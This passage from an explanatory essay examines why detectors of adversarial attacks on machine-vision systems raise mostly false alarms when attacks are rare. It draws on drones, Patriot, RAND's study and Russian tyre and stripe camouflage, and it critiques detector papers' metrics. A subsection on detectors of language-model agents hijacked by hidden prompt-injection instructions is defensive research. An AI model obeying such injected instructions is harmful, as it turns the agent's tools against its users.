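1. Attacks are rare among the units that the detector checks.
2. The detector checks many units.
3. Its false-positive rate is not far below the base rate.
4. Each alarm costs something.

Precision is low when attacks are rare and the false-positive rate is not much lower than the attack rate. Adding more units does not change precision, but it increases the total number of false alarms. Whether those false alarms matter depends on the consequences of each one.

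| Premise | Surveillance camera | Missile seeker | Satellite image archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks are rare per unit | Probably | Doubtful | Probably, in a broad search |
| Many units | Yes | Few targets, many frames | Yes |
| False-positive rate not far below base rate | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Each alarm costs something | Yes, if people review it | Yes, perhaps the missile | Yes, but little |

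The base-rate argument fits the surveillance camera best. The camera runs for long periods, mostly films things that nobody has tampered with, and sends its alarms to people who have other work. The argument's weak point is the assumption that each alarm takes up a person's time, because a program may be able to handle it. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2024) describes a system for self-driving cars that compares the object detector's output for each frame with its output half a second earlier. A patch that makes objects vanish causes a sudden change in the output. When the change is large enough, the system looks for the patch and masks it. A false alarm uses some computing time and at worst covers a harmless part of the picture, so such a system can tolerate many more false alarms than an analyst could.

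A missile seeker is the sensor that guides a missile to its target in flight. It operates briefly, and the target's owner has a strong reason to deceive it, so manipulated inputs may be common. If one target in five were manipulated (an invented figure), a detector with the rates in the drone example would have a precision of 96%, and the base-rate problem would almost disappear.

False alarms could still make the weapon unreliable. A seeker that checked 30 frames a second for 20 seconds would raise six false alarms on average while flying towards an ordinary target, and no analyst could dismiss them during the flight. If a single alarm made the missile break off, most shots at ordinary targets would fail. *FlyTrap* similarly notes that target-tracking drones cannot operate normally if the false-positive rate is unnecessarily high. Those drones are only a rough guide to missiles, whose designers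 publish much less.

An archive of satellite images contains a great many units for the detector to check, especially if it divides each image into small tiles. Most units show fields, sea or cloud, so manipulated images are likely to be rare in a search of the whole archive. An analyst who searches only images of an enemy's airfields faces a different base rate. A pattern painted on a hangar roof also stays there for months and appears in every image of that roof, so manipulated images come in clusters.

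Alarms in an archive are easier to handle because nobody has to answer them within seconds. The U.S. Air Force page lists 42,000 battlefield images from the initial weeks in Iraq. In an archive of that size, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 420 false alarms. One analyst checking 12 an hour would need 35 hours to review them, about a week's work. Even if only a handful of alarms were true, an intelligence agency might consider the review worthwhile.

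### Patriot in Iraq

The same base-rate problem arose in air defence during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a few real threats were hidden among a very large number of harmless objects. Crews of the American Patriot system, which uses radar to find incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Misidentification caused the losses, and neither the official summary nor the other accounts used here attribute them to enemy tampering with the radar data. The case differs from attack detection in that Patriot was trying to recognise missiles, not signs of deception.

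The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance and published a summary of a classified report. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

Other sources support these figures, with some qualifications. Dudney (2003), in *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers*, takes the count of 41,404 sorties from an air force report covering 19 March to 18 April. The count excludes special operations and Army helicopter flights, so the true number was higher. The figure of nine missiles includes only those that Patriot engaged. A military spokesperson quoted in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* said that crews had held fire on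 another six because of where they were going to land. The ratio of sorties to missiles is about 4,600 to 1 with nine missiles and 2,800 to 1 with fifteen.

The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per observation or per sortie. Sixty Patriot fire units were in the region, and each could in principle observe the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board therefore put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions" and concluded that even very improbable failures could lead to losses of friendly aircraft. If every unit had observed every one of the roughly 41,000 sorties, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and the two mistaken firings would amount to fewer than one per million. Counted by sortie, the same two firings amount to one per 20,700.

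Most of Patriot's firings were nevertheless correct. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, which gives a precision of 82%. Sorties outnumbered missiles by 4,600 to 1, but Patriot fired by mistake only once per 20,700 sorties. The premise that false positives are not much rarer than attacks therefore did not hold for Patriot, and its precision was far better than the drone detector's, though still unacceptable with lives at stake.

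That 82% covers only decisions to fire, and the software may have misclassified aircraft more often than crews fired at them. The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado that the system had misclassified as a radar-homing missile. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone could check the target before firing. According to Hawley, this failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare them. The units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

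The Defense Science Board also blamed the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and noted that Patriot units received little information from other radars. It criticised the largely automatic operating mode, in which crews learned to trust the software. That mode suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where fewer objects could be mistaken for a missile and commanders would accept far greater risks. Like the clinician who changes clinics, the Army had moved a test to a place with a different base rate. The Board recommended giving operators more control over the system.

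## How rare attacks are, and how anyone could know

The drone example assumed ten encounters with patched vehicles in 1,000 hours of flight. A real armed force would have to find that number out, and an enemy who hides vehicles has every reason to keep it secret. It is also easy to measure the wrong thing, because a claim that attacks are rare can refer to any of three quantities:

1. Attempts: how many vehicles, aircraft or buildings the enemy has altered.
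2. Encounters: how often one of them comes into a sensor's view.
3. The base rate: the share of checked inputs that are manipulated.

Bayes' theorem uses the base rate, not the attempt rate, but news reports are nearly always about attempts. Suppose the enemy has put patches on 200 of its 2,000 trucks, an attempt rate of 1 in 10. If most of those trucks drive at night or out of the drones' range, the drones may meet only ten of them in 1,000 hours, for ten seconds each. The base rate would then be one second in 36,000.

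The base rate can also change even if the enemy does nothing new. It rises if commanders send the drones to watch supply roads instead of empty fields, or if the software discards frames without vehicles before the attack detector checks them.

### RAND's case for rarity

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argued that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. They used "adversarial attack" to mean a change to an input, calculated from the workings of an AI program in order to fool it.

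In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the American side is looking for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. People can't go through all the data, so software does, and they review only what it reports. The enemy can try to hide the asset or set out decoys to overwhelm the reviewers. Zhang and colleagues studied only the hiding. They also assumed that the enemy must alter physical objects or signals, because changing the data digitally would require breaking into American networks, and an intruder who managed that could do more destructive things. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that, for someone with access to the computers, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones.

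Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small program to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as cars and dogs, and it was right 73% of the time. They then attacked it, varying how much the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the program's parameters | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
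| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

RAND's summary lists "high knowledge requirements" as a reason such attacks are difficult, but in this experiment an attacker who knew none of these things did almost as much damage as one who knew everything. Zhang and colleagues warn that the pictures may have been unusually easy to imitate. The attacker could also change every pixel, which isn't possible when painting a real truck.

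In the other main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patches to a Jeep, drove it around a property in the high desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three object detectors they were trying to fool. Adding patches to images digitally reduced detection to nearly zero, but the printed patches worked much less well. At about 100 feet they could make an object detector report the Jeep as two separate objects. Higher up they had no effect, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues concluded that at realistic surveillance distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle.

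They added that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would not hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the object detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. According to a note, the calculation treats errors in different frames as independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since consecutive frames show the same roof from nearly the same angle, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

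The height limit also varies with the camera, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers. A longer lens would capture the pattern in the same detail from further away. Woo and Lee's roof patch was little more than a metre long, so a patch of practical size can work on a car, at least under conditions that favour the attacker. But a successful test is no evidence that any army uses such patches.

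RAND's better argument is that an enemy has easier options. In a test on recorded speech, a program identified speakers correctly 82% of the time. Noise calculated by an adversarial method reduced that to 70%, while ordinary static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to the adversarial method, which was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech, not ones that identify speakers. But the method also needed full knowledge of the program it was designed to fool, and it stopped working when Zhang and colleagues sent the recordings by radio.

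They reached a similar conclusion for radar. In a simulation, they placed foot-wide metal reflectors on vehicles, and the object detector's average precision (a combined score for finding and naming objects, not the share of alarms that are true) fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining brought it back to 56%. A better-equipped enemy could transmit false radar signals that fool people as well as software, so it would have no reason to fool only the software.

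All this is good evidence that mathematically designed attacks are rare in war, but much weaker evidence that manipulated inputs are rare. An enemy who adds static or puts out reflectors to defeat recognition software is also manipulating its inputs. If these crude methods are cheap and effective, we should expect to see more of them.

### Tyres and zebra stripes

The war in Ukraine has produced some likely examples. In August 2023, a satellite photographed Russian Tu-95 bombers with car tyres laid across their wings at the Engels-2 air base. DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, later reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base.

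The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored images of the target rather than, as some observers thought, to shield the aircraft from drones. It reports that the US military has confirmed this, citing Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. Moore said in a public discussion that computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She then imagined an adversary replacing the tyres with something else once the software had adapted, so she evidently regarded them as a countermeasure. But her quoted remarks contain no evidence of what Russia intended, or of any missile that missed.

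Pictures of Russian trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns began to circulate on social media in 2026. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identifies at least two designs, one with zebra stripes and one with leaf-like swirls, on two makes of truck. The engineer Todd Humphreys explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in the data used to train a recognition program, so the program may not recognise them. The case that the paint is meant to fool machines is stronger than the case for the tyres, because the stripes make a truck easier for people to see, and it is hard to think of another reason to paint a truck that way in a war.

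Sources disagree about whether the stripes work. Gazzetta.gr's *Το καμουφλάζ «ζέβρα» της Ρωσίας* quotes Mykola Kolesnyk, the commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, who promised to keep hitting the trucks however the Russians paint them, but a commander in his position would be expected to say that whether or not the stripes worked. UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Economist, gives a better reason for doubt, which is that people still fly most combat drones and are unlikely to be fooled. An operator with a thermal camera may not notice the paint. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reports that the patterns could hide vehicles from drones but that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to stop working before long.

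| Measure | Does it exist? | Was it meant to fool software? | Did it work in combat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | Yes, satellite images show it | Probably | No public evidence |
| Aircraft outlines painted on runways and aprons | Yes, satellite images show it | Possibly, but they could also fool people | No public evidence |
| Striped trucks | Yes, if the social media pictures are genuine | Very probably | Disputed |

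None of these reports describes a pattern calculated to fool a particular program, as Woo and Lee's was. They also don't give the numbers needed to work out a base rate. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of an article in The Telegraph, reports that a monitoring group located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, but not how many of those vehicles had stripes. Somebody could count the striped vehicles in footage of the strikes, but if the stripes worked, the count would be too low because the best-hidden trucks would not appear in the footage.

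### Decoys, camouflage and jamming

Whether an image counts as manipulated depends on what the adversary intended, which the image alone may not show. If Russian crews put tyres on a bomber to confuse a missile's software, a picture of it is a manipulated input, but if they did it to protect the bomber from explosions, the same picture is a clean input, however strange it looks.

Ordinary camouflage paint should not count as manipulation, because it is meant for human eyes. If it did count, nearly every picture of an army truck would be a manipulated input, and an alarm would indicate little more than that the truck belonged to an army. Decoys are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues regard them as a kind of adversarial attack but left them out of their study. Strictly, a decoy counts only if the enemy means it to fool recognition software, whether or not it is also meant to fool people.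 This distinction is becoming harder to make. In 2024, General David Allvin, the head of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be good enough because advanced algorithms would discount it, The War Zone reported. Anyone who builds a decoy with that warning in mind is trying to fool software.

Satellite-navigation jamming doesn't count as an attack on a perception system. It drowns the satellites' signals in radio noise, so that a receiver cannot work out its position, but it doesn't change the camera's pictures. Spoofing, in which the enemy transmits false signals that give a wrong position, would count if the perception system used that position to recognise places, for example to choose which map to compare with a picture. Jamming can be very common without making manipulated images more common. It may encourage their use indirectly, because machine vision makes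 drones more resistant to jamming, and wider use of machine vision gives the enemy more targets for such images.

These choices can greatly change the base rate. Suppose decoys are in view for ten of the 1,000 hours of drone video. If they count as manipulated inputs, the base rate rises from 1 in 36,000 to about 1 in 100. Now suppose the attack detector recognises patches but flags decoys no more often than ordinary vehicles. It will still flag 1% of the decoy frames, or 360, by chance. Those alarms now count as true instead of false, so precision rises from 0.26% to 1.26%, even though the operators see exactly the same alarms. A base rate is therefore useful only alongside a list of what it includes, and it is better to give separate base rates for patches, painted patterns and decoys, each with its own detection rate.

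### Working backwards from the alarms

An armed force that has run an attack detector for some time knows what share of inputs raised an alarm. If it also knows the detection rate and the false-positive rate, it can work out the base rate. Epidemiologists use the same method, called the Rogan-Gladen formula, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

As before, write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. The alarm share, a, is made up of true and false alarms:

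a = b × d + (1 − b) × f = f + b × (d − f)

If there were no attacks, the alarm share would simply be f. Each manipulated input adds to it because it is more likely than a clean input to raise an alarm. Solving for b gives

b = (a − f) / (d − f)

Suppose that the detection rate d is 95%, the false-positive rate f is 1%, and 1.01% of inputs raise an alarm. The estimated share of inputs that are attacks is then 0.0001 / 0.94, or about 1 in 9,400. This estimate depends on a difference of 0.01 percentage points between the alarm rate and f. If f were actually 1.01%, the estimate would be zero.

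| True false-positive rate | Base rate implied by an alarm share of 1.01% |
|---|---|
| 0.99% | about 1 in 4,700 |
| 1.00% | about 1 in 9,400 |
| 1.01% | zero |
| 1.02% | less than zero, which is impossible |

As a rule of thumb, an error in the false-positive rate produces an error of about the same absolute size in the estimated base rate. In the drone example, the true base rate is about 0.003%, so telling it apart from zero would require knowing that the false-positive rate was 1% and not 1.003%. A false-positive rate is difficult to measure in the field even with less precision, and it changes with the season and the terrain. If the rate rose to 1.1% because the drones had moved to a different valley, and the formula still used 1%, it would give a base rate of about 1 in 900, nearly forty times the true figure.

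Chance variation can hide attacks even if the false-positive rate is known exactly and never changes. In 1,000 hours, the drones' detector raises 36,000 false alarms on average if nobody attacks, and the 100 manipulated frames add 94 alarms. Even if errors in different frames were independent, the number of false alarms would vary between such periods with a standard deviation of about 190, so the extra 94 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The extra alarms would amount to two standard deviations only after about 16,000 hours of flying, or longer if false alarms cluster, as they probably do.

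An error in the detection rate usually does less harm. If the true detection rate is about half of what the laboratory measured, the formula gives about half the true number of attacks. That error is tolerable when the alternative is not knowing whether the base rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The exception is an attack that the detector misses entirely. If it flags striped trucks no more often than plain ones, the striped trucks add nothing to the alarm share, and the formula will not count them however many there are.

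The method works when attacks are common. If one input in five is manipulated and the false-positive rate is 2%, an analyst who believes it is 1% will estimate a base rate of 20.9% instead of 20%. The method fails when the base rate is no larger than the uncertainty about the false-positive rate, which is usually the case wherever the base-rate problem is serious.

Analysts could instead check a random sample of alarms and count the true ones. The base rate is then the share of inputs that raise an alarm, times the share of alarms that are true, divided by the detection rate. This calculation doesn't require the false-positive rate. In the drone example, a sample of 3,800 alarms would contain about ten true ones, enough for a rough estimate. At 12 alarms an hour, one person would need about 317 hours to check them. But this method also misses whatever the detector misses, and it works only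 if analysts can recognise an attack. Zhang and colleagues say that the time it takes to discover an attack on an AI system depends on luck, statistical warnings and how often people make spot checks. They also point out that an attack meant to hide something is designed to go unnoticed.

### An enemy who chooses when to attack

A deeper objection to all these estimates is that an enemy chooses when to attack. The disease in the medical example does not adapt to the test or become more common when the doctor is busy, but an enemy can wait until the defence has relaxed and then attack everywhere at once. A base rate measured over a quiet winter may therefore be useless once an offensive begins.

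Axelsson wanted someone to derive the base rate from a model of how intruders behave. A simple model of this kind is the inspection game from game theory, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

Imagine that the enemy decides for each vehicle whether to manipulate it, and the defender decides for each alarm whether to review it. The attack detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% per vehicle. The enemy gains 1 point if a manipulated vehicle gets through and loses 4 if the defender exposes it. A vehicle that the enemy leaves alone scores nothing. For the defender, a review costs 1 point, and exposing a manipulated vehicle is worth 100. (The numbers are invented, and each side counts in its own points.)

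If the defender reviewed every alarm, the enemy would gain nothing from manipulation and would stop. Every alarm would then be false, so the defender would stop reviewing them and the enemy would start again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. Reviewing an alarm is worthwhile if more than 1% of alarms are true, so the enemy manipulates just enough vehicles to keep precision at 1%, at a base rate of about 1 in 9,400. The defender reviews about 21% of alarms, just enough that the enemy gains nothing on average from manipulation.

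Now suppose engineers cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%. If the enemy carried on as before, about 9% of alarms would be true, and the defender would review them all. So the enemy cuts back until the base rate is about 1 in 94,000 and precision is 1% again. The defender is better off, because there are fewer attacks and fewer false alarms. But a typical alarm is no more likely to be true than before, because precision in this game depends on the resources a review takes and the value of that review, not on the quality of the detector.

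A battle changes the enemy's incentives. If the gain from getting a vehicle through rises from 1 to 10 points, the defender would have to review about 75% of alarms to deter the enemy, and until it does, the enemy should manipulate every vehicle it can. If the gain exceeds 76 points, even reviewing every alarm would not deter the enemy, because its gains from the 5% of manipulated vehicles that the detector misses would outweigh its losses from the ones caught. The base rate could therefore jump from 1 in thousands to nearly all vehicles without any change in the detector.

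Real armies adapt more slowly than this because they don't know each other's payoffs and crews need time to paint trucks. Zhang and colleagues expect that an attack would work only once if the other side noticed it, because retraining the software against a known example is easy. Moore was less optimistic and worried that retraining could take six months, only for the adversary to change the pattern the next day. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* quotes a warning that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may start flagging logos on civilian vehicles. This suggests that attacks will come in waves, with a new pattern spreading while it works and disappearing once the defence catches up.

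An enemy can also exploit the quiet periods. Operators who have spent months dismissing false alarms may keep dismissing alarms when the battle starts. In RAND's scenario, the enemy could speed this up by setting out decoys until the reviewers were overwhelmed and had to ignore the AI system.

The objection is sound, but it applies to the use of a single base rate, not to Bayes' theorem. The practical answer is to report precision for a range of base rates and state which theatre and phase of a conflict each is meant to represent. Below is an example for a detector with the same rates per vehicle.

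| Situation (with invented base rates) | Base rate per vehicle | Precision | Share of vehicles that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet border | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 1.005% |
| Contested area, no offensive | 1 in 2,000 | 4.5% | 1.05% |
| Supply road where the enemy has started painting trucks | 1 in 100 | 49% | 1.9% |
| Major offensive | 1 in 10 | 91% | 10.4% |

A commander who disagrees with these base rates can substitute others, since the likelihood ratio of 95 is the same in every row. The last column also shows when the Rogan-Gladen formula would help. The alarm shares for the quiet border and the contested area are too close for any realistic measurement of the false-positive rate to separate them. But in the offensive, 100 vehicles would raise about ten alarms instead of one, and operators would notice within hours. Snow or unfamiliar terrain might cause a similar rise. And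 if the enemy had saved a new pattern for the offensive, the alarm share might not rise at all, because the detector would never have seen that pattern.

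## Why laboratory scores overstate usefulness in the field

A commander needs a detector's detection rate and false-positive rate to work out its precision on a quiet border or in a major offensive. Papers on attack detectors often lead with accuracy, F1 or AUROC instead, usually measured on test sets in which attacks are common. A detector can score above 95% on such a test and still raise almost only false alarms in the field.

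### The drone detector in the laboratory

The attack detector in the drone example has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose its developers test it on 1,000 manipulated frames and 1,000 clean ones. A test set with about as many manipulated inputs as clean ones is called balanced.

| | Manipulated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 950 | 10 | 960 |
| **No alarm** | 50 | 990 | 1,040 |

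In the laboratory, the detector classified 1,940 of the 2,000 frames correctly, so its accuracy was 97%. Of its 960 alarms, 950 were true, so its precision was 99%. Over the contested area, its precision was 0.26%. Its detection and false-alarm rates were the same in both places, but the laboratory set had equal numbers of clean and manipulated frames, while the drone footage had 35,999 clean frames for each manipulated one.

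Developers have good reason to balance a test set. If only one frame in 36,000 were manipulated, they would need 36 million frames to include 1,000 attacks. A balanced set measures the detection and false-alarm rates reasonably well with far less work, but its precision does not predict precision in the field, where attacks are much rarer.

### How each score changes as attacks become rarer

The table gives three scores for the same detector at different base rates. It also gives the accuracy of a program that never raises an alarm.

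| Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms at all | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97.0% | 50% | 99% | 0.97 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 99% | 49% | 0.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 99.999% | 0.095% | 0.002 |

As attacks become rarer, accuracy rises slightly while precision falls sharply. Accuracy is the average of the detector's success rates on manipulated inputs (95%) and clean ones (99%), weighted by how common each kind is, so it approaches 99% as the share of clean inputs grows. Below a base rate of about 1 in 96, the detector is less accurate than a program that labels every input clean. Meehl and Rosen wanted psychologists to make this comparison.

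F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so F1 falls when precision is low. It can therefore reveal the base-rate problem, but only if the test set has a realistic share of attacks. F1 also does not count clean frames that raise no alarm. If the developers added a million of these to the test set, the false-positive rate would fall almost to zero, but F1 would not change.

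Accuracy, precision and F1 describe a detector at one threshold, while average precision covers every threshold. To calculate it, one gradually lowers the threshold, records the precision each time the detector catches another manipulated input, and averages the results. Researchers often treat it as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where recall is the detection rate. Since each precision depends on the base rate, the average does too. A program that scores inputs at random has an average precision of about 0.5 on a balanced test set and about 0.001 if one input in 1,000 is manipulated.

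AUROC also covers every threshold but does not depend on the base rate. It is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A program that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always ranks them correctly gets 1. If every manipulated frame is paired with every clean frame, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the manipulated frame scores higher. Ten times as many clean frames of the same kind would produce ten times as many pairs and ten times as many correct ones, so the share would stay the same.

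The same property makes a high AUROC easy to overrate. An AUROC of 0.999 means that, on average, 0.1% of clean frames score higher than a manipulated one, which is one clean frame in the balanced test set but 3,600 in the drones' 1,000 hours of video.

### Three detectors for images

#### The In-Q-Tel test

In-Q-Tel is a non-profit company that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a post on its website, Van Etten asked whether a program could find the patches that researchers use to hide objects from the air. He digitally pasted ten patches from earlier papers onto 1,667 satellite images, varying their size and position. He then trained an object detector to look for the patches instead of aircraft. It had an F1 of 0.999 on a separate test set of 1,029 images.

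Van Etten concluded that patches this easy to find give little reason to worry. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), the paper behind the post, suggests running a patch detector alongside the original object detector. Whether that would work depends on how often the patch detector raises false alarms, because nearly all real satellite images would have no patch. The post gives neither a false-positive rate nor the number of test images without a patch, and readers can't calculate either from F1.

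If half the test images had no patch, one false alarm and no missed patches would give an F1 of 0.999 and a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. Precision would be about 34% if one field image in 1,000 had a patch, and 0.5% if one in 100,000 did. But one missed patch and no false alarms would also give an F1 of 0.999. And if every test image had a patch, the test would provide no evidence about images without one.

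#### AD²

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built an attack detector for self-driving cars. It compares the overlapping views from three cameras at two successive moments, because an attack is likely to make the views inconsistent. They tested it in a driving simulator against blur caused by sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that make the software detect objects that aren't there.

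The test set had 1,780 clean samples and 890 of each attack, so 60% of the samples were attacks. AD² had a measured detection rate of 100% and a measured false-positive rate of zero. If those were its true rates, its precision would be perfect at any base rate.

The 1,780 clean samples are too few to show that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate were about 1 in 600, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 1,780 independent samples. At that rate, precision would be 37% with one attack in 1,000 inputs and 0.6% with one in 100,000. The test result is therefore compatible with precision anywhere from those figures to 100%. The true uncertainty is greater, because the clean samples all came from one 1,130-metre route through a simulated town, and many must have looked alike.

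The paper also gives results for CyberDet, an older detector included for comparison. CyberDet's accuracy was 98.1%. It caught 98.9% of attacks and flagged 2.5% of clean inputs, but a reader has to look carefully to find these two rates because the paper lists separate true-positive and false-positive rates for each class of input, including "normal". The false-positive rate for the normal class, 1.1%, is the share of attacks that CyberDet mistook for normal inputs and therefore missed. A reader who took it for the false-alarm rate would expect fewer than half of the actual false alarms.

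#### AEGIS

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, designed a detector with several stages. A first filter looks for signs of five known kinds of attack. The system then makes ten altered copies of the image, for example by flipping or blurring it, and measures how much an image-recognition program's answers vary between them. The idea is that these harmless changes change the answers more often when somebody has manipulated the image. A last stage uses these measurements to classify the image and estimate how uncertain that classification is.

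The test set had 10,000 clean images and five manipulated versions of each, one for each kind of attack. Attacks made up 83% of the set, so a program that raised an alarm on every image would have had a precision of 83%. Boughdiri and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.7%, an AUROC of 92.1% and an average precision of 90.2% for the complete system. How much better than chance the average precision is depends on how they calculated it. Random scores would give about 83% on the whole test set, but about 50% if each kind of attack was compared separately with the clean images.

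The paper doesn't give a false-positive rate for the complete system, so readers cannot calculate its precision in the field. It does give one for the first filter, which caught 89.6% of attacks and rejected 3.8% of clean images. The paper also reports a precision of 93.4% for this filter, but those two rates would produce a precision of 99.2% on a test set that was 83% attacks. Attacks would have to make up about 37.5% of the images to produce 93.4%. The reported precision must come from different data or a different calculation, and readers would do better to use the two rates.

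| Detector | Attacks in the test set | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel patch detector | Not given in the post | Not given | Not given | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |
| AD² | 60% | 100% | 0%, but possibly up to 0.17% | 37% to 100% | 0.6% to 100% |
| CyberDet | 60% | 98.9% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.04% |
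| AEGIS, first filter only | 83% | 89.6% | 3.8% | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| AEGIS, complete system | 83% | Not given | Not given | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |

CyberDet's precision on its own test set was 98%, but if one input in 1,000 were an attack, 96 of every 100 alarms would be false. These three papers can't establish how common such reporting is among vision detectors. None of them tested physical patches or paint, the manipulations most relevant to hiding vehicles.

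### Two studies from other fields

Researchers who study other kinds of detector have measured the gap between test scores and precision more directly.

#### Hijacked software agents

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and payment services. An attacker can hijack it with hidden instructions (prompt injection). Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of programs that look for signs of hijacking in records of an agent's actions. Eight used test sets that mixed normal records with attacks or other anomalies, which made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the eleven varied this share to see what would happen if attacks were rarer. The audit was not a systematic review, and Abbasi and colleagues say they may have missed relevant work.

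They then tested several detectors themselves. One was a simple statistical program that used features such as which tools the agent had used and how many steps it had taken. Its AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold set on the training data, it caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the others. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

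The choice of innocent sessions mattered as much as the base rate. Some were ordinary, while others were "hard negatives", innocent examples that are easy to mistake for attacks. The program flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The 7.6% figure applies only to the test set's mixture, in which 27% of the innocent sessions were hard negatives.

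#### Images made by AI

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, studied programs for telling AI-generated images from photographs. An AI-generated image is not necessarily an attack on a perception system, but the statistical problem is the same. They compared Quorum, which combines several detectors, with its best single detector on a test set of 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 artificial faces.

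| | Best single detector | Quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial faces missed, out of 1,000 | 99 | 40 |
| Photographs wrongly flagged, out of 1,000 | 7 | 66 |
| Total mistakes | 106 | 106 |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| F1 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Precision if 50% of images are artificial | 99% | 94% |
| Precision if 1% are artificial | 57% | 13% |
| Precision if 0.1% are artificial | 11% | 1.4% |

Quorum and the single detector made the same number of mistakes, so their accuracy was the same, and Quorum had a slightly higher F1. But most of the single detector's mistakes were missed artificial faces, while most of Quorum's were false alarms. When artificial images are rare, there are few to miss and many photographs to flag wrongly, so Quorum's mistakes become much more numerous. Someone who chose Quorum for its higher F1 would find that nearly nine in ten of its alarms were false at a base rate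 of 1%.

Singh and colleagues say that the low base rate reverses the ranking, which is true of F1 but not of every score. The single detector already had higher precision on the balanced test set, and a higher AUROC (0.996 against 0.990). These small differences did little to suggest that its precision would be more than four times the other system's at a base rate of 1%.

### What arithmetic can and cannot correct

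An unrealistic share of attacks in the test set is the easiest fault to correct, because it doesn't require repeating the experiment. Anyone who knows the detection rate and the false-positive rate can put them into Bayes' theorem with a more realistic base rate, as in the table of vision detectors.

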